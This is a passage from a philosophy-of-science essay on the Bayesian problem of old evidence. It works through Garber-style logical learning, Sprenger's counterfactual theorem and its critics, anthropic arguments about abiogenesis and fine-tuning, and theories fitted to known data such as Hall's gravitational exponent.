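0.2 × 0.328 + 0.8 × 0.928 = 0.808,

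but her credence in two heads is 1. If she divides by 0.808 to make her posteriors sum to 1, her credence in the 0.8 bias rises from 0.8 to about 0.92 without any new evidence. With Skyrms's chances in place of imaging, the likelihoods are correct, but combining them with her present credences raises the figure to about 0.94, the double counting we met before.

Schwarz shows that, given centring, the two kinds of supposition agree (p(E||T) = p(E|T)) exactly when becoming certain of T would leave p(E||T) unchanged. The woman's present credences do not meet this condition, because becoming certain of the 0.4 bias would raise her subjunctive probability for two heads from 0.328 to 1.

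Her credences from before the tosses pass the test, if we again let the moved probability follow the chances. Half of her credence was then on the 0.8 bias. Imaging on that bias leaves this half in place and moves the other half to worlds with the 0.8 bias. Two heads have probability 0.64 within each half, so p(E||T) is 0.64, the same as p(E|T). For the 0.4 bias, both are 0.16. The weighted sum is 0.4, and the theorem gives the correct posterior of 0.8 for the 0.8 bias. Ordinary conditioning on the same credences gives the same numbers without moving probability between worlds.

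## Whether counterfactual probabilities explain the rise in confidence at discovery

Garber thought that counterfactual credences could not help with the dynamic problem, because Einstein's confidence in November 1915 rose "not counterfactually, but actually". He held that Einstein had learned R, the proposition that T entails E. Richard Jeffrey and Ilkka Niiniluoto published similar diagnoses in the same year, 1983. The history fits, because the draft theory of 1913 had given the wrong figure, and Einstein could not tell what his new equations would give until he did the calculation. Pregel takes a more extreme example from Niiniluoto. Eighteen centuries after Aristarchus proposed a Sun-centred system, Copernicus showed that such a system explains why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky.

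### How someone can be unsure of a logical truth

The diagnosis conflicts with logical omniscience, which Bayesians usually derive from betting arguments. Suppose T does entail E, so that R is true. Anyone with a credence in R below 1 would accept a bet against R at long enough odds, and would lose it however the world turned out. To avoid such a Dutch book, she must be certain of R from the start. Conditioning on R then leaves p(T) unchanged, for the same reason that conditioning on a known E does.

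Garber thought this was an absurd standard of rationality. He held that being ignorant of the smallest prime number above a million should be no more irrational than being ignorant of how many books the Library of Congress holds.

He first considered letting people revise the likelihood directly. Someone who discovers that T entails E would set p(E|T) to 1 and adjust her other credences to fit. This is a natural way to describe the effect of a derivation, but it fails for old evidence because anyone who already knows E has p(E|T) = 1 and so has nothing to adjust.

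Garber therefore treated R as something to condition on, like an observation. Most Bayesians had imagined a scientific robot with a language for the whole of science, but Garber proposed a hand-held calculator that deals with one problem at a time. A physicist enters T, E and R, and the calculator treats each as a unit without internal structure. The three can be true or false in eight combinations. R is false in four of them, so a bet against R no longer loses in every combination, and a credence in R below 1 is coherent. One further rule, p(E|T and R) = 1, gives R its meaning by excluding the case where T and R are true but E is false.

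Garber's model describes the possibilities a person has to allow for because she has not yet done the calculation. She will still lose her money if she bets against a true R.

Garber then proved that R can raise the probability of T even when E is certain. In his numerical example, E has probability 1 and the credences in T and R are as follows.

| | R true | R false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
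| T false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

When someone who has known E all along learns R, their actual credence in T rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

But other coherent credences give the opposite result. If the top row is 0.1 and 0.3 and the second row is 0.3 and 0.3, the totals stay the same, but learning R lowers the credence in T from 0.4 to 0.25. When E is certain, R raises the probability of T exactly when R is more probable given T than given not-T. Garber's proof shows that R can raise the probability of T, but it doesn't show when a reasonable person's credences will have this result.

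### When the discovery should favour the theory

Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, tried to say when. His example is Newton, who in Jeffrey's reconstruction expected his theory of gravitation to explain the tides before he knew in detail how they behave. Let N be the proposition that T entails not-E. Jeffrey's key assumption is that a person's confidence in T would not fall if she learned only that T entails either E or not-E:

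p(T|R or N) ≥ p(T).

The rest is short. Someone who is certain of E gives "T and N" a probability of 0, because a true theory cannot entail a falsehood. So whatever credence in T falls on "R or N" falls entirely on R, and it follows that

p(T|R) ≥ p(T) × (1 + p(N)/p(R)).

This is higher than p(T) as long as N had a nonzero probability. The theory becomes more credible because the calculation could have refuted it but did not.

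However, the assumption is too strong. Sprenger reports an odd consequence that Earman noticed. If R and N are equally probable, learning R must at least double the probability of T, so no theory that starts above 0.5 can satisfy the assumption. Suppose that T has a probability of 0.6, and R and N have 0.3 each. T can then be true in at most half of the cases, weighted by probability, in which "R or N" is true. Learning that T has some definite implication for E must therefore lower T's probability from 0.6 to 0.5 or less. This is reasonable, because there was an even chance that the implication would be the wrong one.

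Sprenger's main objection is that Jeffrey confuses a reason to work on a theory with a reason to believe it. Scientists should like theories that make definite predictions, but such theories have more ways of being false, and Karl Popper argued that this makes them less probable.

David Lewis had suggested an easier case to Jeffrey, in which a person is already sure that T has some definite implication for E. "R or N" then has probability 1, and p(T|R) = p(T)/p(R). Earman considered this too strong for general relativity, because Einstein had not proved that his solution to the equations was unique. But near certainty is enough. If Einstein's credences were 0.3 in T, 0.5 in R, 0.45 in N, and 0.05 in the possibility that his theory settled nothing about the anomaly, then his credence in T and R together was at least 0.25, and learning R would raise his credence in T to at least 0.5. These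 numbers are invented, but Einstein had good reason to expect a theory of gravity to give some figure for Mercury, and he had already seen one theory give the wrong figure.

Hartmann and Fitelson's *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2015) replaces "entails" with "adequately explains" and also considers the theory's best competitor. This gives four possible situations. The credences in the table are illustrative.

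| Which theory adequately explains E? | Credence in T |
|---|---|
| Only T | 0.5 |
| Both T and its competitor | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.4 |
| Only the competitor | 0.1 |

Hartmann and Fitelson require T to be more probable if only T explains E than if neither T nor its competitor does, or if only the competitor does. If both explain E, T must be more probable than if only the competitor does, and at least as probable as if neither does. Together, these conditions ensure that learning that T explains E raises the probability of T, and they are much more plausible than Jeffrey's assumption.

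Eva and Hartmann point out that these conditions still leave a gap, because none of them compares "only T" with "both". If "both" has a probability of 0.7 and the other situations have 0.1 each, the credence in T starts at 0.73. Learning that T alone explains E would then lower it to 0.5, which makes no sense. Eva and Hartmann close the gap by requiring "both" and "neither" to be equally good for T, so that "only T" is always the best situation for it.

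### Sprenger's theorem

Sprenger's 2015 solution combines Garber's R with counterfactual credences, p*. These are the credences of his imagined scientist, who understands the theory but lacks the full observational record and is an imperfect logician. Sprenger places three conditions on p*.

1. If T is true and entails E, then E is certain: p*(E|T and R) = 1.
2. If T is false, whether it entails E makes no difference to E: p*(E|not-T and R) = p*(E|not-T and not-R). This probability must be above 0.
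3. If T is true but does not entail E, then E must not be too probable: p*(E|T and not-R) must be below the odds on R given T, divided by the odds on R given not-T. In symbols,

p*(E|T and not-R) < [p*(R|T) / p*(not-R|T)] ÷ [p*(R|not-T) / p*(not-R|not-T)].

He proves from these that p*(T|E and R) > p*(T|E). For someone who takes E into account, learning that T entails E raises the probability of T.

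He motivates the second condition with a story about a ski trip. Steven has had to cancel a holiday in the Alps because his employer would not give him leave. Steven then mentions that if he were going, he would soon buy a new winter jacket. We already know he is not going, so the remark should not change our opinion about whether he will buy a jacket, though he may still buy one because it is cold at home. In the same way, if we are sure that Nostradamus's astrology is false, learning what it predicts should not make us expect those events more or less.

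If E had probability 1, the first two conditions would be trivial. In the second, both sides of the equation would be 1, because someone who has seen Steven's new jacket is certain of it whatever she supposes about the trip and whatever he says. The third condition would require R to be more probable given T than given not-T, which, when E is certain, is equivalent to R raising the probability of T. Sprenger needs p* because the theorem would otherwise assume what it is supposed to prove.

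To illustrate the theorem, suppose p*(T) = 0.3 and R has probability 0.5 whether or not T is true. E is certain if T and R are both true, and otherwise has probability 0.2. The ratio of odds in the third condition is 1, so all three conditions hold.

Before the scientist learns R, T may or may not entail E, so

p*(E|T) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

The likelihood of E given not-T is 0.2, so the Bayes factor in favour of T is 3, and

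p*(T|E) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14) = 0.56.

Once she learns R, the likelihood of E given T becomes 1 and the likelihood given not-T stays at 0.2. The Bayes factor rises to 5, and

p*(T|E and R) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.14) = 0.68.

R alone would have left the probability of T at 0.3. R raises that probability only by making E stronger evidence for T, which is a sensible account of what a derivation contributes.

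One of Eva and Hartmann's two criticisms of the theorem is that the imagined scientist's credences are too vague. Cosmologists who understand the same theories and the same data disagree about how probable the data make dark matter, so a sound understanding of theory does not determine a single p*. This criticism is fair as applied to exact values, but the theorem requires only the three conditions, which many different sets of credences satisfy.

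Their other criticism is that nothing justifies the third condition as a general rule. Someone can be very confident that it is sunny while knowing that she is sitting at her desk and that this has nothing to do with the weather. So p*(E|T and not-R) can be very close to 1. But a high value violates the condition only if R is also evidence against T. Suppose that R has a probability of 0.4 given T and 0.5 given not-T, and that E has a probability of 1 if T and R are both true and 0.8 otherwise. With p*(T) still at 0.3, learning R then lowers the credence in T, given E, from 0.32 to 0.30.

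Eva and Hartmann are right that the third condition does not always hold, and Jeffrey described a case in which it fails. If a theory of acupuncture turned out to entail the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light, we would trust the theory less, because it would probably contradict itself and therefore entail everything. But a good account of discovery should not imply that every entailment supports a theory. The third condition excludes cases in which the entailment is itself a strong reason to doubt T.

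### Einstein already knew the anomaly

Pregel's more basic objection is that Einstein already knew about the anomaly when he made his discovery, whereas Sprenger's theorem concerns someone who does not know E. Pregel therefore suggests that Sprenger has found "an elegant solution to the wrong problem".

The worked example shows how much this matters if we vary only the probability of E when T and R are not both true.

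| Probability of E unless T and R are both true | p*(T\|E) | p*(T\|E and R) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.563 | 0.682 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0.391 | 0.462 | 0.070 |
| 0.9 | 0.311 | 0.323 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 0.301 | 0.302 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

If Einstein's credences were like those near the bottom of the table, the theorem can't explain why he had palpitations.

Pregel considers five replies. Sprenger could say that nobody is completely certain of an observation, so the theorem applies approximately to Einstein. The table shows why this does not help, and Pregel proves a general limit. If R alone does not favour T, and E has a probability of 0.99, R can raise the probability of T by at most about 0.01. Einstein's calculation raised his confidence in T by much more than that.

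A better reply is that the theorem does take E into account, because both probabilities it compares are conditional on E. We could therefore identify Einstein's actual credences with p* conditioned on E. In the original example, he would be certain of E and have a credence of 0.56 in T, and learning R would raise that credence to 0.68.

Pregel answers that the original problem then returns. If the actual credences equal p* conditioned on E, then p*(T|E and R) equals p(T|R), and p*(T|E) equals p(T). He argues that p(T|R) equals p(T), so the rise disappears. But he derived that equality for an ideal Bayesian who is certain of every logical truth. Sprenger's scientist, like Einstein, lacks that certainty. In the example, someone who has conditioned on E has a credence of about 0.69 in R, so she can still learn R, and learning it raises her actual credence in T by 0.12.

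R makes a large difference to her confidence in T and none to that of the person in the bottom row of the table, though both are certain of E, because they connect R with T differently. The person in the bottom row thinks R equally probable whether or not T is true. For the person who has conditioned on E, R has a probability of 0.83 if T is true and 0.5 if it is false. She knows that the anomaly is real, so she expects a true theory of gravity to account for it and has less reason to expect this of a false one. Requiring R to be more probable if T is true seems natural for a theory of gravity and a known orbit, though Pregel calls it "rather odd". Einstein had hoped for such an explanation of the anomaly since 1907.

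This reply therefore succeeds, given the extra premise that Einstein's credences were what they would have been if he had started from p* and learned E. He never held p*, so the premise is about which credences were reasonable for him, not about his history. Counterfactual credences aren't strictly necessary for describing the rise in confidence, since Garber could describe it with Einstein's actual credences in T and R, but p* adds a reason for those credences to be connected in the right way.

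Sprenger might also accuse Pregel of begging the question by insisting on actual credences. Pregel replies that anyone may check whether a proposed solution fits its problem, and that Garber had already distinguished the two questions in 1983. This seems right, because Sprenger presents the theorem as a solution to the dynamic problem, so we can ask whether it explains a change in what somebody believed.

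Another reply is that Bayesian confirmation theory has always been about counterfactual credences, as Howson once held. Then p*(E) is usually well below 1, so there is no problem of old evidence to solve. But Pregel points out that Sprenger's theorem is then not needed either. Howson rejected all solutions of Garber's kind in 2017, even after giving up subtraction. However we define confirmation, Einstein became more confident when he finished his calculation, and this reply doesn't explain why.

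In the last reply, from the 2019 book *Bayesian Philosophy of Science*, Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann say that the theorem solves a "hybrid" problem. They aim to explain whether R should count in favour of T for every scientist in the community, not to reconstruct why R persuaded the person who discovered T. They judge the support by a counterfactual probability function, as in the static problem, but the new information is R, as in the dynamic problem.

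Pregel thinks this combines two separate proposals. The first is to study a community instead of Einstein. He sees some sense in this, since Einstein may have been unusually fond of his own theory, but it does not help with old evidence, because the other physicists knew about the anomaly too. The second is that even a counterfactual theory should explain what scientists gain by working out what their theories imply. Pregel accepts that Sprenger's theorem may explain this.

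The hybrid problem is worth solving because a physicist who read Einstein's paper in 1915 could ask how much doing the calculation had strengthened the case for general relativity. In the worked example, the Bayes factor for the anomaly rises from 3 to 5, whatever prior she gives the theory. She can answer her question this way without stating how confident Einstein was the day before. A logically omniscient person using Howson's subtraction cannot get the same answer, because they would have set the likelihood at 1 from the beginning.

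### Theories that explain a fact without entailing it

General relativity entails a definite figure for Mercury, but many theories only make the evidence probable. Sprenger proved a second version of his theorem for such theories. In this version, R is the proposition that T explains E, p*(E|T and R) can be somewhat below 1, and the limit in the third condition is lower by the same factor. If R is independent of T, the third condition requires E to be more probable given T and R than given T and not-R.

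Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, accepts the theorem for entailment but rejects this extension, along with Hartmann and Fitelson's solution. Suppose doctors know a patient has lung cancer and want to know whether he smokes. They also know how common the disease is among smokers and non-smokers. These frequencies already settle how confident they should be that he smokes, so being told that smoking explains lung cancer should make no difference. If the doctors did not already know the frequencies, they have new evidence, and there is no problem of old evidence.

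Kinney imagines a case without frequencies, in which two materials are stored together for the first and only time and the warehouse catches fire. Chemists later develop a theory on which a fire was probable but not certain. The fire seems to support the theory, but Kinney thinks nothing justifies the conditions Hartmann and Fitelson need. We might expect a true theory of such events to explain this one, but there are no other events of this kind. If the theory rests on more general facts about how materials burn, there are frequencies after all, and they provide the justification.

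The objection is convincing for the lung cancer case, where the doctors already have the likelihoods they need. It is weaker against Sprenger in the warehouse case if R is the claim that T gives the fire a high probability, say 0.9, rather than the claim that T explains it. A chemist who has not worked out what the theory implies for these two materials may reasonably start with a lower likelihood, which the calculation then raises. With the other numbers from the worked example, learning R raises the probability of T, given the fire, from 0.54 to 0.66. Discovering a probability can therefore strengthen old evidence in much the same way as discovering an entailment.

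Kinney would still say that something is missing, because probabilities alone do not distinguish a frequency that just happens to hold from one explained by a cause or a law. Two people can assign the same probability to a smoker's getting cancer when only one of them knows why the disease is so common among smokers. This limitation applies to Bayesian confirmation theory in general and does not affect Einstein's calculation.

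### Being the only theory that explains the fact

Eva and Hartmann avoid counterfactual credences altogether. They argue that old evidence supports a theory when people come to think that no other available theory can account for it. Let A be the proposition that T is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E. Their model has one condition, stated in actual credences with p(E) = 1:

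p(T|A) > p(T|not-A).

A scientist need not become certain of A, because Jeffrey conditioning also covers smaller changes in her credence. Suppose that T has a probability of 0.8 given A and 0.2 given not-A. If a physicist's credence in A rises from 0.1 to 0.7, her credence in T rises from 0.26 to 0.62. Eva and Hartmann think this happened in 1915. By then, neither Vulcan nor the ring of matter that Hugo von Seeliger had proposed around the Sun was a serious competitor. If several good theories had explained the anomaly, Einstein's calculation would have impressed people much less.

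Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, still prefers solutions based on what a theory and its competitors explain. He calls the use of counterfactual credences "rather ad hoc" and repeats the old question of how far back in time they should go. He does not discuss Pregel's objection or the hybrid problem he and Sprenger described five years earlier.

The model accounts for an actual rise in confidence, and it has the attractive consequence that ruling out a competitor can strengthen a theory without anyone learning anything new about the theory itself. But its one condition is equivalent to A supporting T, so the assumption supplies most of the explanation. Eva and Hartmann agreed with Sprenger that one of Earman's conditions begs the question because it is too close to what Earman wanted to prove, and a critic could say the same of theirs.

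The model also gives a strange result when two theories succeed together. Suppose the physicist learns that T and a new rival both yield 43 arcseconds. A is then false, so her credence in T falls from 0.26 to 0.2. Yet T has passed a test it could have failed, and the anomaly now favours both theories over Newton's. Eva and Hartmann could reply that p(T|not-A) should change in such a case, but Jeffrey conditioning requires it to stay the same. Hartmann and Fitelson's model separates "both" from "neither" and "only the competitor", so it can treat the joint success as confirming T.

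## Two test cases: our own existence and theories fitted to known data

Although Einstein could have grown up without hearing about Mercury's anomaly, nobody could have grown up in a world without life. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this makes life on Earth useless as evidence about how easily life begins. Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, sets out the argument with two hypotheses, that abiogenesis (the origin of life from non-living matter) is easy on planets like Earth and that it is hard. We exist whichever is true, so life on Earth has a likelihood of 1 under both hypotheses, and observing it leaves their probabilities unchanged.

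Whitmire points out that this is the arithmetic of Glymour's puzzle. But Carter's argument adds the premise that nobody could look around and find no life, which philosophers call an observation selection effect. An astronomer, by contrast, might have looked at Mercury and found no anomaly. The likelihood in Carter's argument could therefore be set at 1 because we already know that life exists, or because we could not have observed anything else.

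The second reason is no better than the first if it is meant to apply to every hypothesis. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, takes two examples from Juhl's *Fine-tuning and old evidence* (2007). Our existence is evidence against the hypotheses that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago and that a pandemic wiped out humans 1,000 years ago. We could not have observed our own extinction, but we have excellent reason to think neither event happened.

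Carter could accept both examples, because each hypothesis contradicts our existence. But an asteroid strike might instead have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all life. Our existence then has a likelihood of 0.01 if the asteroid struck and, for simplicity, 1 if it didn't, which favours "no asteroid" by a factor of 100. If both likelihoods were 1, our survival would be no reason to doubt that it struck.

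Monton's *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence* (2006) gives a stranger example with exact numbers. God tells you that a closed box contains a ball, either black or white, and you give each colour a credence of 0.5. God then says that a random number from 1 to 20 determined both the ball's colour and whether the universe could support life.

| Number | Can the universe support life? | Ball |
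|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | No | Black |
| 10 | No | White |
| 11–19 | Yes | White |
| 20 | Yes | Black |

The universe does support life, so the number was at least 11, and your credence in a white ball should rise to 0.9. One could object that the evidence is God's explanation rather than the existence of life. Monton replies that raising your credence requires both, since someone who heard the explanation without knowing that the universe supports life would stay at 0.5.

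### Setting aside one's own existence

On the present-belief reading, life has a likelihood of 1 whether the ball is black or white, so combining the likelihoods with equal priors would leave your credence in each colour at 0.5. Subtraction gives the right answer, but it requires the credences of someone who doesn't know that anyone exists. Eells's believer would have died without E by bad luck, whereas nobody could fail to know that anyone exists. Even if the credences need not belong to anyone, it is hard to say what information remains after the subtraction.

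Monton shows this with an argument for the existence of God. Physicists have calculated that life would be impossible if certain constants of nature, such as the masses of some particles, had slightly different values. Some philosophers conclude that a universe that permits life would be very improbable unless God had chosen the constants. To assess this, Monton uses "ur-probabilities", the credences a person would have if she were not certain that the universe permits life. But she can set that certainty aside in several ways:

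- She can suppose that she knows the form of the physical laws but not the constants in them. The calculations about the constants then strengthen the case for God.
- She can suppose that she knows which particles exist but not the laws that govern them. Calculations about the constants in our particular laws then make no difference.

Monton finds no conclusive reason to prefer either starting point. He adds that the prior has to change too. Most believers base their present confidence in God partly on facts that entail the existence of life, such as the life of Jesus or the complexity of the human eye. If they keep that confidence as their prior, they count the existence of life twice.

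Luke Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, thinks the ur-probabilities are unnecessary. He holds a version of the support view, on which the likelihood does not depend on what anyone knows. His background information contains mathematics and theoretical physics but nothing about which possible world is actual, so it is clear what to leave out. He then needs a probability distribution for the constants that does not depend on observation. For one constant, he spreads the probability evenly up to the largest value that current theories can handle, and gets a probability of about 10⁻³³ that the value permits life. This figure is only as reliable as the assumption of an even spread, and Barnes calls the choice of such distributions an open research question.

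Supposing T avoids these difficulties when T itself specifies the chance of E. If an asteroid with a 99 per cent chance of destroying all life had struck, life would have had a 1 per cent chance of surviving, and we can see this without imagining that we do not exist. The hypothesis that God exists specifies no such chance. Monton mentions the view that God's ways would be too mysterious for us to predict whether God would create a universe with life.

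### Whether life begins easily

Whitmire applies the counterfactual reading to Carter's argument by evaluating the likelihoods as of a time before life began, when Earth was like any other lifeless planet with suitable conditions. His 2025 paper compares how long abiogenesis typically takes with how long a planet stays habitable. Because the time for abiogenesis depends mainly on chemistry and the habitable period depends mainly on the Sun, he expects one to be much longer than the other. As a check, he notes that only 38 of about 3,000 known radioactive half-lives are within a factor of ten of the Earth's orbital period.

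If abiogenesis is easy, meaning that it typically takes much less time than a planet stays habitable, the likelihood of life on Earth was about 1. If it typically takes much more, Whitmire puts the likelihood below 1/10. The Bayes factor in favour of easy abiogenesis is then above 10, and with equal priors its posterior probability is at least about 0.91. In his 2022 paper, Whitmire had used the timescales to set the prior for easy abiogenesis close to 1, which assumed most of the conclusion. He corrects this in the later paper by using them to set the likelihoods.

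Whitmire is right that the likelihoods need not be 1, but his claim that this removes the selection effect doesn't follow. The asteroid hypothesis is about one planet and Monton's is about one box, but Whitmire's hypotheses are about all Earth-like planets, and if life begins on any of them, someone may be there to ask the question. Suppose hard abiogenesis gives each planet a 0.1 chance of life. The chance that life begins somewhere is 0.1 with one planet, 0.65 with ten and 0.995 with fifty. If the evidence is only that life began somewhere, the Bayes factor falls from 10 to 1.5 and then almost to 1. This restores Carter's conclusion without assuming that known facts have a likelihood of 1.

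Whitmire's analogy with human conception has the same gap. Suppose a couple has a 0.85 chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 0.01 chance with it. Given equal priors, your existence makes it 99 per cent probable that your parents did not use contraception. This inference is sensible because the hypothesis is about one couple. But Whitmire extends the reasoning to the hypothesis that conception is easy for humans in general. With billions of couples, somebody would probably exist to consider that hypothesis even if conception were hard.

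So we have to decide whether E is "this planet has life" or "some planet has life". Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compare our situation to running a simulated universe that reports the details of one randomly chosen inhabitant, if it has any. On that model, the probability of getting any report is the probability that life begins somewhere. Others accept the self-indication assumption, on which a hypothesis gains support from making a particular observer's existence more likely. They could keep Whitmire's factor of 10, but Brewer and colleagues object that the assumption strongly favours any theory with an enormous population. This dispute is about which E to use, so a counterfactual reading of p(E|T) can't settle it.

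Our existence is evidence even on the weaker description. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, accept Whitmire's argument and apply it to civilisations capable of communicating across space. If a theory predicts an average of n such civilisations in the observable universe, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. This is 63 per cent when n is 1 but only 5 per cent when n is 0.051, which they take as a lower limit. Our existence is therefore evidence against theories on which the whole observable universe would probably be empty, but it hardly distinguishes theories that predict ten civilisations from those that predict ten billion. For that we would need evidence such as a second, independent origin of life. Spiegel and Turner's *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) points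 out that we had to find ourselves on a planet with life, whether or not our galaxy contained another.

### Theories with adjustable numbers

Carter's argument sets likelihoods at 1 when they may be lower. When someone builds a theory to fit a known fact, the likelihood can really be 1 even though the fact supports the theory very little. For example, Asaph Hall chose an exponent of 2.00000016 for his law of gravity because it accounts for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, so the anomaly is as probable on his law as on general relativity. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) attributes to Elie Zahar the view that a theory merely accommodates evidence if someone built it to fit that evidence, and otherwise predicts it, regardless of when the evidence became known.

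A Bayesian can explain the difference by averaging the likelihood over the exponents that Hall's kind of law allowed before anyone used the data on Mercury. Suppose the exponent could exceed 2 by anything from 0 to 0.0000016, with every value equally probable. For such small changes, the extra advance is proportional to the excess, so it could be anything from 0 to about 430 arcseconds a century. The astronomers' figure of 45 ± 5 covers 10 of those 430 arcseconds, so the average likelihood of the anomaly is 10/430, or about 0.023. General relativity gives 43 with no exponent to adjust, so its likelihood is 1 and the Bayes factor in its favour is about 43.

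One can also treat the law with the fitted exponent as a separate theory. The likelihood is then 1, but the prior has to be lower, because this law is only a small part of the original one. Suppose the law with an open exponent has a prior of 0.1.

| Version of Hall's law | Prior | Likelihood of the anomaly | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent open | 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.0023 |
| Exponent within the fitted range | 0.0023 | 1 | 0.0023 |
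| Mistake: open prior, fitted likelihood | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The first two rows give the same result, so fitting the exponent gives no advantage. Luke Barnes makes the same point about theories that "pre-cook" their parameters. He also shows that better measurements can increase the penalty for a free parameter. Suppose one theory allows a constant to have any value from 0 to 1 and another fixes it at 0.5. A measurement of 0.45 ± 0.2 favours the second theory by a factor of only 2.5, but a measurement of 0.50002 ± 0.00005 favours it by 10,000.

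When T leaves the exponent open, a counterfactual reading should use the likelihood averaged over possible exponents. Physicists had no reason apart from Mercury to choose 2.00000016, so anyone who subtracts the anomaly has to subtract that choice too. We get the same answer by supposing T, because T is true in worlds with many different exponents, and the advance is about 43 arcseconds in only a few of them. If T specifies the exponent, the likelihood is 1 on either approach, and the penalty for fitting the exponent to the data has to be included in the counterfactual prior. The Bayes factor between general relativity and the fitted law is then 1, so reporting it alone would be misleading.

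The average depends on the range of exponents we allow. If the excess could be as large as 0.001, the advance could reach about 269,000 arcseconds, and the Bayes factor in favour of general relativity would be about 27,000 instead of 43. Both figures favour general relativity, but Hall's idea alone doesn't determine which range to use.

### How much support remains

Eells thinks that if E guided the formulation of T, and T was meant to explain E, then E does not confirm T at all. He therefore considers p(T|E) = p(T) the correct result in such cases. He grants that T can still have support from its simplicity, from independent evidence, or from the fact that it would explain E, but granting the last of these restores much of the support he had ruled out.

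The rule also seems too strict. In *Postlude on old evidence*, Eric Christian Barnes (2009) points out that known evidence clearly supported Mendeleev's periodic law. Fitted data can provide real support, for example when someone tosses a coin 20 times and then proposes whichever bias fits best. The last column assumes that every bias from 0 to 1 was equally probable before the tosses.

| Heads in 20 tosses | Likelihood if fair | Likelihood at the fitted bias | Average likelihood over all biases |
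|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0046 | 0.218 | 0.048 |
| 11 | 0.160 | 0.177 | 0.048 |

With 16 heads, the fitted bias of 0.8 beats a fair coin by a factor of 47. The average reduces this to about 10, which is still good evidence that the coin is not fair. With 11 heads, the fitted bias of 0.55 still does slightly better than a fair coin, but the average favours the fair coin by a factor of more than 3. The best-fitting bias can never do worse than a fair coin, so its likelihood alone can't be a sound test of whether the coin is biased.

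Sprenger considers R, the proposition that T accounts for E. If someone adjusts T's parameters until it explains E, then R is certain given E, so p*(T|E and R) = p*(T|E) and learning R adds no support for T. Learning R adds more support when R is surprising. This captures a difference between Hall, who chose his exponent to get the right answer, and Einstein, who had to wait for his theory to yield the right answer. Strictly, Sprenger's theorem doesn't cover cases like Hall's, because its conditions imply that R is less than certain given E. Sprenger's approach also measures only what R adds, so we still need the average likelihood or the lower prior to say how strongly E itself supports T.

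### When it matters who knew what

Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, use a hypothetical murder case based on a real one to examine fitting theories to known data. Someone has stabbed a drug dealer in a park. Police saw the defendant running away with the victim's blood on his clothes, and a local resident had seen nobody else nearby. The defendant says he was only a witness and that the killer was "a huge Samoan guy". About 1 per cent of the local population are Pacific Islanders. A consultant reports that DNA from the scene is about 300 times more probable if it came from a Samoan.

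Mortera and Thompson start with equal probabilities of guilt and innocence. They assume that a guilty man who knew about the DNA report would certainly blame a Samoan, but that one who didn't know would do so only 5 per cent of the time. With all the evidence included, the probability of guilt is over 90 per cent if the defendant knew about the report when he told his story, and 36 per cent if he didn't. His knowledge matters because it changes how probable his statement is if he is guilty. Hall's knowledge of the anomaly could not affect Mercury's orbit, so the criminal case is a better model of biased testimony than of fitted theories.

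Their account of fitted theories is closer to the coin example. Researchers test whether fruit improves digestion, find little support, and then narrow the theory to kumquats because the kumquat results look good. The results may be less probable on the kumquat theory than they seem, since some of the pattern may be due to chance. Mortera and Thompson read p(E|T) as how likely E would be if T were true, and conclude that fitting can lead people to overestimate this probability. This explains the error well for kumquats, where the theory does not say how large the effect should be. It doesn't apply to Hall's law with its exact exponent, which does give the anomaly a likelihood of 1. The mistake there is to combine that likelihood with the prior for the version that leaves the exponent open.

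Mortera and Thompson note that some scholars think Einstein took the anomaly into account when he developed general relativity. They accept that this might have inflated the likelihood, but not enough to cancel the theory's advantage over Newton's, and they cite a calculation by Jefferys and James Berger that puts the Bayes factor at about 30. General relativity has no exponent that Einstein could have adjusted to suit Mercury. But the anomaly influenced his choice of theory, since the draft's 18 arcseconds were among his reasons for dropping it. To allow for this, a physicist has to judge how plausible general relativity would have been, compared with the draft and other possible theories, if nobody had measured the anomaly.
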